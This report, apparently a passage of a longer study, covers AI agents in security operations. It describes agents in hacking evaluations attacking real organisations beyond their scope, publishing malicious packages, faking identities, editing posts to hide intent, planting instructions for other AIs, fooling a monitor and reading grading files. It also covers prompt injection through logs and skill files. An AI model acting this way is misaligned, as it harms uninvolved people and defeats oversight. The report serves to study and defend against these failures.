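A good agent gives analysts little reason to keep checking its work. The agent in the million-alert example dismissed about 990,000 alerts, of which five were real attacks, or one in 198,000. An analyst who rechecked 50 dismissed alerts every working day would find a mistake about once in 16 years. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching for rare events for only about half an hour.

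Experiments outside security confirm that people let wrong suggestions through. In one described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees proposed awareness training as a remedy, but Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors who had received AI training.

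People can also make the opposite mistake and rely on a model too little. In another trial in Sánchez's review, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently failed to benefit from many of its better answers. Analysts in the university SOC overruled their agent too often to have been simply agreeing with it, but they accepted every "harmless" verdict, which could reflect either good judgement or over-reliance.

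The effect on analysts' skill probably also depends on how they use a model. Thurner and colleagues cite a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to a language model over ten months, mostly to understand commands and gather context. Analysts still have to reach a verdict after asking what a command does, but they only have to agree if the model gives them a finished report.

### Will there be fewer beginners?

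A company that hires fewer junior analysts saves money at once but later runs short of senior ones. Suppose a SOC loses two senior analysts a year and needs four years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring beginners, those already in training can fill the gaps for about four years. After that, it has to recruit experienced people from elsewhere, which cannot work for long if every SOC has stopped hiring beginners.

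*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that penetration testing could lose its training route in this way. It bases the warning on Bainbridge and studies of other professions, not on a count of trainees.

The evidence on hiring is mixed. A recruiter told Infosecurity Magazine that AI had shifted demand towards people with AI expertise without necessarily reducing the number of security vacancies. Beginners may still find fewer openings, because employers now ask more of them. *The Capability Transfer* reports that 35% of entry-level job advertisements across all kinds of work require AI skills. None of this shows how many new analysts SOCs are training, or how much those analysts learn once an agent handles the simple cases.

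### The case that agents help people learn

Routine triage may be worse training than assumed so far. Hahn and colleagues report that analysts who never get beyond following playbooks often stagnate, burn out and leave. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of research, likewise links monotonous junior work to high turnover and argues that automation would free analysts for complex investigations and threat hunting. A SOC that keeps more of its beginners could end up with more experts, even if each beginner handles fewer alerts.

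In a survey reported in ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools*, nearly half of security professionals said AI had reduced their stress, but 32% said it had increased it, partly because they had to check its output. Managers decide how to use the time that agents save, and can give it to hunting or take on more customers with the same staff.

Agents can also teach analysts directly. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that a language-model assistant had greatly sped up training for new staff at an office in India, where turnover was high. The assistant writes lessons and tests for different skill levels, and it writes new questions so that trainees can't just memorise old ones. At another company, junior analysts can query a knowledge base instead of interrupting senior colleagues. Neither company gave figures on what the trainees had learned.

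*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises Microsoft's trial of its own assistant with 149 novice analysts. With the assistant, they were 7% more accurate and about 26% faster. But the trial measured their work while they were using the tool, so these gains don't show that the analysts themselves became more skilled.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with detection software did better in later examinations than those with conventional training. There were only six of them, so differences in ability could account for the result. The Norwegian beginners improved while they had the software but showed no clear lasting benefit.

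### What experts keep to themselves

Experts who can explain a decision may still prefer not to. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* with 61 professionals in human resources, sales, marketing and management. Each worked through a realistic problem, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager, then explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model turned the answers into a draft skill, which the participant could correct. The researchers then asked for permission to store the material for reuse by either other professionals or AI systems, chosen at random for each participant.

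Thirty of 31 participants (97%) agreed to share with people, but only 23 of 30 (77%) agreed to share with AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to be sure of its size. Participants in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise and more control over how others interpreted it. Five of them said they feared being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Some also doubted that AI could handle nuance or show compassion. Both groups worried that their advice would lose its context.

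None of the participants worked in security, and the problems were simulated. Analysts whose own jobs are at stake might hold back more, and those whose employers require them to contribute might agree but leave out the most useful parts. *The Capability Transfer* points to an underlying conflict between companies' reliance on senior staff for knowledge and their efforts to turn those people's tasks into instructions.

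A security skill will probably contain a sound general procedure but lack some of the expert's rarest knowledge. Conversations are especially hard to obtain. Among participants who agreed to share with AI, 87% released their written reasoning but only 65% released their conversations. The figures for sharing with people were similar, so the main concern was probably privacy rather than AI. Still, a SOC skill built only from formal documents would miss much of the local knowledge that staff pass on in conversation.

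Participants in the AI group said they would be more willing to share if they received credit and could later correct, restrict or withdraw their contributions. Some preferred to stay anonymous. A SOC can offer much of this by giving each skill a named owner who can change it, as SpecterOps does, and by letting other contributors choose whether to be named. Several participants also wanted a guarantee that the system would not replace them, which is harder for a SOC to give if it is adopting agents to employ fewer analysts.

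## What harm can these agents do?

An agent that can break into the system it is supposed to test can also break into other systems. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents taking hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations that had no part in the tests. An opponent can also mislead agents through the text they read, and ordinary mistakes by agents can waste effort, hide an intruder or shut down a healthy system.

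### Four tests that reached real systems

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and disclosed a fourth incident in September. In each case, a Claude model was taking a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text, the flag.

Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, the models had internet access even though their prompts said they had none. No prompt stated which systems were in scope or where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, as is usual in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

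| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Took over another organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's data | Its budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag on its target | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | It lost access |
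| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named software that did not exist | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran | The session timed out |

The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a machine belonging to somebody else, assumed that the machine was part of the exercise and used a password stored there to gain full control.

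Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. The document in its exercise told developers to install a package that was missing from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open an account, including by looking for a phone number and money to pay for one. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026, although that was the correct year.

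PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that an outsider had identified the package independently.

### Incidents at other organisations

Anthropic began its search because of a disclosure by OpenAI on 21 July. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to TechSpot, they also compromised accounts at four other online services.

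The models appear to have been seeking information about their own test. Willison (2026) says they were trying to get the solutions. The evaluation group METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports its conclusion that the models were trying to understand how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and 700 took part in the attack. The Claude incidents, by contrast, each involved a single agent using a connection that was already open.

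AISI's case was different again because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the 17 actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five.

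In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm but notes that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped several of the attempts.

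Meta and Google have also reported incidents. Google's model gained access to three outside systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites these incidents as evidence that the problem affects several companies' models.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had said in their written reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the prompt had given them grounds to think so. After a fuller analysis in September, Anthropic changed its view and named two faults in the models themselves:

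- **Biased reasoning:** a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.
- **Recklessness:** a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

To test for bias, the researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1%. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%.

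This gap is not all bias. The fresh copies did not know what the model had been told, and someone who has good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence than someone who has none. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and that each independent sign it sees is ten times as likely on the real internet. The odds in favour of a simulation then change as follows:

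- at the start: 99 to 1
- after one sign: 9.9 to 1, or 91% sure
- after two signs: 0.99 to 1, or 50% sure
- after three signs: 0.099 to 1, or 9% sure

Mythos 5 could reasonably have dismissed the first sign. It could not reasonably have dismissed signs of this strength for hundreds of actions.

Resampling gives stronger evidence because it keeps the context. The researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in the run, changed what it had just seen, and recorded what it did next. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

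A blunt statement in the latest tool result that the host was on the public internet, not a replica, worked better. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

The position of an instruction also mattered. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then counted how often the model stopped:

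| Model's turns since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

This is a warning for anyone who writes skills, because an agent reads a skill near the start of a task and may take hundreds of actions before a line about scope becomes relevant. However, the experiment did not test rules that were in place from the beginning, and a model might follow those more reliably than a reminder given after it has started to go wrong.

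Järviniemi and colleagues found similar persistence in the AISI case. They edited the summary of earlier work that the scaffold gives an agent when its working text becomes too long. Even with 16 additions indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25. When they simply asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

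### Knowing the target is real

When asked during the attack whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time. But in 75% of its answers it also said that it was authorised to be there, because it could reach the site from the exercise and the name matched. When the researchers then asked who had granted this permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

Its actions also depended on permission, although it did not ask whether there were any limits. When the test was rerun unchanged, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). A system notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

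The internal research model looked like the good example in July because it stopped when it recognised a real company. Later reruns from the point where it had stopped suggest that this was partly luck, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them.

The model behaved much better when the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. In every rerun, it gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 might have done the same if its command for ending the task had worked. Agents seem to be especially dangerous when they are given an impossible task and no way to end it.

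All these reruns continue a run that was already going wrong, with another model simulating the outside world's responses. This makes them better evidence of which changes affect a model's behaviour than of how often it would misbehave from a fresh start.

### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic and AISI each built simulated tests of the harm these agents can do. Anthropic gave models a hacking challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios. The figures from Järviniemi and colleagues include only runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the last stage of the attack.

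| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 scored far above the other Claude models in both tests. The two columns differ so much for the later models partly because a model can fake an identity and go no further. Anthropic's test also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so its percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

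It is less clear whether the later models would be safer in real work. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. In AISI's test, they were much more likely to suspect that someone was checking their behaviour than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently outside one. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but Järviniemi and colleagues apply the same caution to all the recent Claude models.

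OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Astra also described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its rate on a real network could be quite different. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater ability may explain part of the rise. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, rather than harm. A more capable model would overcome more of those obstacles.

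### A faulty set-up or a faulty model?

Some security professionals see these incidents mainly as failures of containment. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, points out that the Claude models used weak passwords and other well-known weaknesses, so the usual defences would have stopped them. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models had received false information, and some had an impossible task and no way to end it.

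The set-up cannot explain everything, though. Under the same simulated conditions, Mythos 5 acted harmfully more than twice as often as Opus 5. AISI had not disconnected the internet or told the agents that it had. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the scope, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

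Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, which its employees found more usable and which did only slightly worse on tests of its behaviour. It now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In later tests, which scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased, the released model averaged about 4.1 and a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8.

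The two explanations are compatible, since a sealed environment would have prevented the harm and a better model would have done less of it. Their relative importance depends on the work, because the less a team can contain an agent, the more it has to rely on the agent's judgement. A laboratory can disconnect its tests, and AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. A penetration tester's agent has to reach a live network. Filters can keep it to the client's addresses, but it can still delete records there, and it may find passwords that open a supplier's systems. McKerchar warns that an agent pointed at a company's own systems may go after that company's suppliers without anyone's permission.

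None of this shows that such attacks are common in ordinary testing. The ARTEMIS agents in the Stanford study stayed in scope, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Penetration testers do give the model that instruction, so Anthropic's assessment offers them limited reassurance. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, testers with an agent went outside the authorised scope far more often than those without one.

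Most of this evidence comes from organisations examining their own tests. METR agreed to investigate the Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it does not establish what caused the incidents.

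### Text written by an opponent

An attacker can also make an agent do harm through prompt injection, which is planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack resembles SQL injection, which programmers can largely prevent by keeping commands and data apart. A language model receives its task, rules and tool results as one continuous text, with no equally strict separation.

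Security agents are unusually exposed because reading an opponent's material is their job:

- **Logs.** An intruder chooses some of the words that end up in the records, such as the name of a file or the address of a web page. An agent that follows planted text could dismiss the alert about the intruder.
- **Web pages and documents.** A testing agent reads the pages of the system it is attacking, and a hunting agent reads threat reports from many outside sources. Either could pick up a false statement about what is in scope.
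- **Skill files.** An agent is supposed to obey a skill, so a malicious one does not have to disguise its instructions as data. It can also contain scripts, which run with whatever permissions the agent has. A popular public skill could reach many teams at once.

The filename "Reverse(1)" misled the university SOC's agent, which shows that outside text can sway a verdict even by accident. An intruder would want to push the verdict the other way, toward benign.

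The reruns of the Claude incidents provide some measurements, although researchers, not an attacker, wrote the text in them. The notice that cut Opus 4.7's activity from 69% to 23% appeared in output from the system under attack. Obeying it was right in that case, but an intruder could put the same notice on a machine that the owner wants tested, and an agent could not easily tell the difference. The operator's message had a stronger effect, which suggests that the person in charge influenced the model more than text from a tool did, but the tool's text still had considerable influence.

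A misleading explanation can likewise keep a monitor from raising an alarm. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because the monitor accepted the claim that everything was simulated. A SOC agent could make the same mistake if it reads an intruder's explanation alongside their actions.

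Agents have also tried to manipulate other agents. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them, and tried to get developers' coding assistants to run malicious code. AISI reports that these attempts failed. But an agent also left public messages explaining to others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those agents shared the writer's goal, so this is weaker evidence of manipulation than if they had acted against their own task. It still shows that an agent may act on instructions a stranger has left on a public website.

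Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. Suppose that planted text misleads an agent once in 100 attempts, that the attempts are independent and that an intruder can place 200 of them in the logs. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

The damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The university's agent could only read records and draft a report, so the worst it could do was mislead an analyst. An agent with administrator rights could delete evidence, grant access or disconnect machines.

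### False alarms and false comfort

Most mistakes involve neither an opponent nor a badly behaved model. A false report wastes the time people spend on it. In the earlier example based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate, an agent produced about 240 false alarms a day. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 60 hours, or the full working day of seven or eight analysts. False findings from a penetration test waste time in a similar way.

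A missed intrusion is usually worse because it gives people a reason to stop looking. In one documented case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and reported three incidents. It had used AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company did not find the fourth incident, an attack from January, until August, when it was gathering records for METR.

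The search could miss intrusions because its records were incomplete, like those of a log platform that receives data from only ten of twelve servers. The victims did not supply the missing information. When Axios published *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

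Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is a small test of recall. A method that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and incidents already found once may be easier to find than the rest. AISI has similarly checked about 40,000 older records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

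### Shutting down healthy systems

An agent that can contain an attack can also cause an outage. The university's agent recommended isolating a working server because of the "Reverse(1)" filename, and would have taken it offline if it had been able to act. The early version of Opus 4.6 mistakenly made a simulated target machine unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's.

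The rarity of real attacks makes automatic containment expensive. The agent in the triage example flagged 95 real alerts and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose it isolated a server after each one, with the costs used earlier for the payroll server on an ordinary day, which were $20,000 for a needless isolation and $400,000 for leaving an intruder connected:

- loss prevented = 95 × $400,000 = $38 million
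- cost of needless isolation = 9,999 × $20,000 = $200 million

The company would spend more than five dollars for every dollar it saved. With this agent, automatic isolation saves money only if each needless isolation costs less than about $3,800. That might be true of an office laptop, which its owner can do without for an hour, but hardly of a server the whole company depends on. A lower false-alarm rate would raise this limit, as would having a person check before the agent acts on an important machine.

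These calculations cover only accidental false alarms. An intruder who learns which signs make the agent isolate a machine could deliberately produce them to make it take healthy systems offline.

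## How do people keep charge of these agents?

People can prevent a harmful action by an agent, stop it midway or discover it afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight of automated decisions as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In security work, the safeguards start with the agent's written scope and end with a review of what it did.

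### Scope and permissions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) advises testers to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits in every prompt, and to phrase any limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents instead falsely stated that the models had no internet access.

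Clear wording helps an agent that would otherwise misunderstand its task, but it helps less when an agent loses track of a limit hundreds of actions later or reasons its way around it. Software outside the model should therefore enforce the limits too. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), from the security non-profit OWASP, requires a scope check before each action, a list of allowed actions that the model cannot change, and a list of critical systems that are always off limits. These controls block an address outside the agreed range even if the agent believes it is allowed. They do not help if somebody typed the wrong range, or if a permitted command deletes customer records on a permitted machine.

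Narrow permissions limit the damage in such cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six government agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, recommends giving an agent its own identity, the minimum access its task requires, and temporary credentials for powerful actions. In one example, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent could change only the software it updates, it could not delete them.

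Permissions cannot prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs. A triage agent that can only read logs can still dismiss a real attack. A testing agent may find passwords that give it access nobody planned, so it still needs a network filter even if its account has few rights.

### Isolated test environments

Isolation can contain an agent that has ignored its instructions. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block every outside connection by default except the one to the model, and to check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out, under close supervision, and confirm that the challenge they set has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.

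The check before each evaluation would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's incidents. An unknown flaw, like the one OpenAI's models used to escape, is harder to find in advance. Suppose that one run in 1,000 finds a way out. The chance that at least one run escapes is:

- in 20 trial runs: 1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2%
- in 5,000 test runs: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99%

Anthropic accordingly recommends long trials before large evaluations. But full isolation is impossible for an agent that has to work on a live network.

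### Approval gates

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent. The six agencies advise that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need consent, and that any request to delete logs should wait for review. OWASP requires a safe default when nobody answers in time, so that a missing reply does not count as consent.

An approval gate can catch an action that the agent is allowed to take but shouldn't in this case, such as isolating the payroll server on payday. Whether the reviewer catches it depends on what they are shown. According to guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a common mistake is to show reviewers the proposed action without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences.

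The agent can also influence the decision by how it presents the choice. A note about OWASP's standard on GitHub points out that the order of the options and the choice of default affect what people choose, even when nobody means to manipulate them. A reviewer is probably more likely to approve "Isolate now (recommended)" than the same command in a neutral layout with the evidence for and against it. Software other than the agent could produce the neutral layout.

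Approval gates also tend to present one action at a time, so a reviewer may approve ten steps that each look harmless but together cause harm. OWASP's standard addresses this by requiring a cumulative risk score.

### Watching ARTEMIS at work

The Stanford test of ARTEMIS combined several of these safeguards with live observation. A member of the research team watched each agent throughout its run and could see its plans and stop a bad one before it affected a machine. The university's IT staff monitored the network's logs and equipment, where they could see the agent's effects, including any missing from its own record.

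The watchers were computer science students with experience in networking and security, and the IT department trained them beforehand. Lin and colleagues gave them precise limits. Any system not on the approved list was out of scope, including those of suppliers and cloud companies. Unsafe actions included phishing attempts and anything that could cause an outage, lock people out of their accounts or permanently damage data.

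A watcher could stop an agent in three independent ways:

1. End the agent's process.
2. Shut down the computer it was running on.
3. Cut that computer's network connection.

The second and third would work even if the agent's software had stopped responding to commands.

The researchers saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity. This is a good result for the agents, but it left the supervision untested. The researchers would have had to stage a violation to find out whether the people watching would have noticed it and reacted in time.

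Watching is also expensive. The two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours each, so watching each run separately takes 32 hours of a person's time. At the study's rate of $60 an hour for a professional tester, a watcher would raise the hourly cost of the cheaper version from $18 to $78. Even then, one person could hardly read everything that up to eight helpers were doing at once, and some harmful commands finish in less than a second.

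### Records and later review

An agent's own log can be incomplete. If the agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the log may contain only the command that started the script. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded activity from outside the agent, including every file, program and network address that the agent or its scripts used. Its rules detected four of five kinds of attack hidden in malicious skills and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

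Fifty runs is a small sample. Even if the rules wrongly flagged 5% of runs on average, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no false alarms in 50 runs. The rules would probably also need changes for penetration testing, where reading password files and contacting unfamiliar machines are part of the job.

Outside records can reveal odd behaviour behind a correct result. Bühler and colleagues looked at ordinary tasks that an agent had completed correctly in all three attempts. In 18% of these cases it had also done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the testers' grading files.

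The six agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs so that the agents cannot alter the evidence. They also warn that agents produce long, repetitive logs, which makes it hard to find what matters.

A later review can find mistakes that every other safeguard missed, but only after any harm has happened and only in the records reviewed. If four runs in a large set went wrong and a team reads a random 5% of the set, the chance that it reads at least one of the four is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Before its incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

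### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. While it added more layers, it paused hacking tests of unreleased models run by outsiders, and briefly paused its own. It moved its high-risk hacking tests to more isolated environments and continued to have its own models look for ways to escape test environments.

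The company also added an automatic check that runs while the agent works. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who doesn't have to react within seconds because the agent has already stopped. Both kinds of test have resumed with the new measures in place.

Anthropic searched recent transcripts of its own tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its isolation tools. It did find that models had made use of faulty configurations, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

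Human review had also failed earlier, during training. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to opportunities to cheat. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents and is tightening its rules for dismissing warnings.

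Anthropic's post doesn't report how many escape attempts the automatic check misses. A penetration tester can copy the explicit scope and the automatic check, but not the full isolation.

### How much can people check?

Suppose that the agents in a large SOC send people 400 escalations a day, and that a careful check takes six minutes:

400 × 6 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

Reviewing 400 escalations at six minutes each would take five analysts a full eight-hour day. If the SOC could spare only one analyst, each escalation would get 72 seconds. AWS warns that sending every action to a person tires reviewers and leads them to approve actions automatically, which would add to the over-reliance that analysts already report. The law firm DLA Piper argues that reviewers need authority, competence, independence, time and information, and that without these, human review can exist in name only.

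If an agent needs constant correction, it may also not be ready for production. According to the EDPS (2026) checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its owner has dealt with the risks. The checklist covers decisions about individuals, but the principle also applies to an agent that regularly proposes to isolate healthy servers.

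Analysts can check an agent's answer faster if it cites its evidence. The six agencies recommend that agents show where the main parts of an answer came from. An analyst can then open the record behind a claim, as the university's analysts did with their agent's screenshots, instead of repeating the search. If this cut the average check from six minutes to two, the 400 escalations would take 13 hours and 20 minutes.

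Citations help a reviewer judge what is in a report, but not notice what is missing. In APTInvestBench, even the best model often left out evidence it had found. A list of the agent's searches would help reviewers notice such omissions, though reading it takes time.

### Which decisions to keep for people

The larger saving comes from asking people about fewer things. The strongest reasons to ask are that an action is irreversible, costly or outside the agreed scope. An organisation might divide the decisions like this:

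| Action | Consequence of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | A wrong verdict, but no change to any system | The agent |
| Isolate an office laptop for an hour | A short interruption | The agent, with a check soon afterwards |
| Isolate the payroll server | Staff may not be paid on time | A person, beforehand |
| Delete records | Permanent loss | A person, beforehand |
| Test a system outside the scope | Harm to somebody who never agreed | The system's owner |

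In the last row, unlike the others, the tester's own manager cannot approve the action. If 20 of the 400 daily escalations needed a decision beforehand, a reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five hours.

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a single table with a row for each kind of work, recording how independently the agent may act, who answers for it and when the permission expires. An expiry date forces the team to reconsider the permission after the model, the network or the staff have changed. Zeltser suggests widening an agent's autonomy as it earns trust.

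### Machine speed or consent first?

Some security professionals want agents to respond to attacks without waiting for a person. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for letting AI detect and repair threats at machine speed. *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the security expert Yagub Rahimov thinks people may struggle to keep up with coordinated groups of attacking agents but sees no reason to panic. *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (TechTarget, 2026) raises the problem of scale, because companies will soon run thousands of agents.

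The best argument for this side is that waiting for approval is risky too. If approval takes 20 minutes, an intruder has 20 more minutes to copy data, and approval may take much longer at night. The company can reconnect a laptop that it isolated by mistake, but it cannot get stolen data back.

The best argument for making agents ask first is that they also make mistakes at machine speed. One wrong conclusion or piece of planted text could lead an agent to disconnect hundreds of computers before anyone notices. The six agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions.

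The earlier rule for isolating a server can help to decide between them, with p again the probability of a real attack and F the cost of a needless isolation. The loss to count here is only L, the extra damage an intruder does while the agent waits. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the agent should act at once when:

p × L > (1 − p) × F

The triage agent in the earlier example flagged 95 real alerts and 9,999 harmless ones, so L would have to be at least 105 times F. The answer depends on the machine and on the agent's precision:

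- **Payroll server, same agent.** With F at $20,000, the delay would have to cost more than $2.1 million. That is over five times the $400,000 assumed earlier as the whole loss from leaving an intruder connected, so the agent should wait.
- **Office laptop, same agent.** If F is $100, the delay has to cost only about $10,500, which is plausible if an intruder is copying files.
- **Payroll server, better agent.** If half of the flagged alerts were real, acting at once would make sense when the delay would cost more than $20,000.

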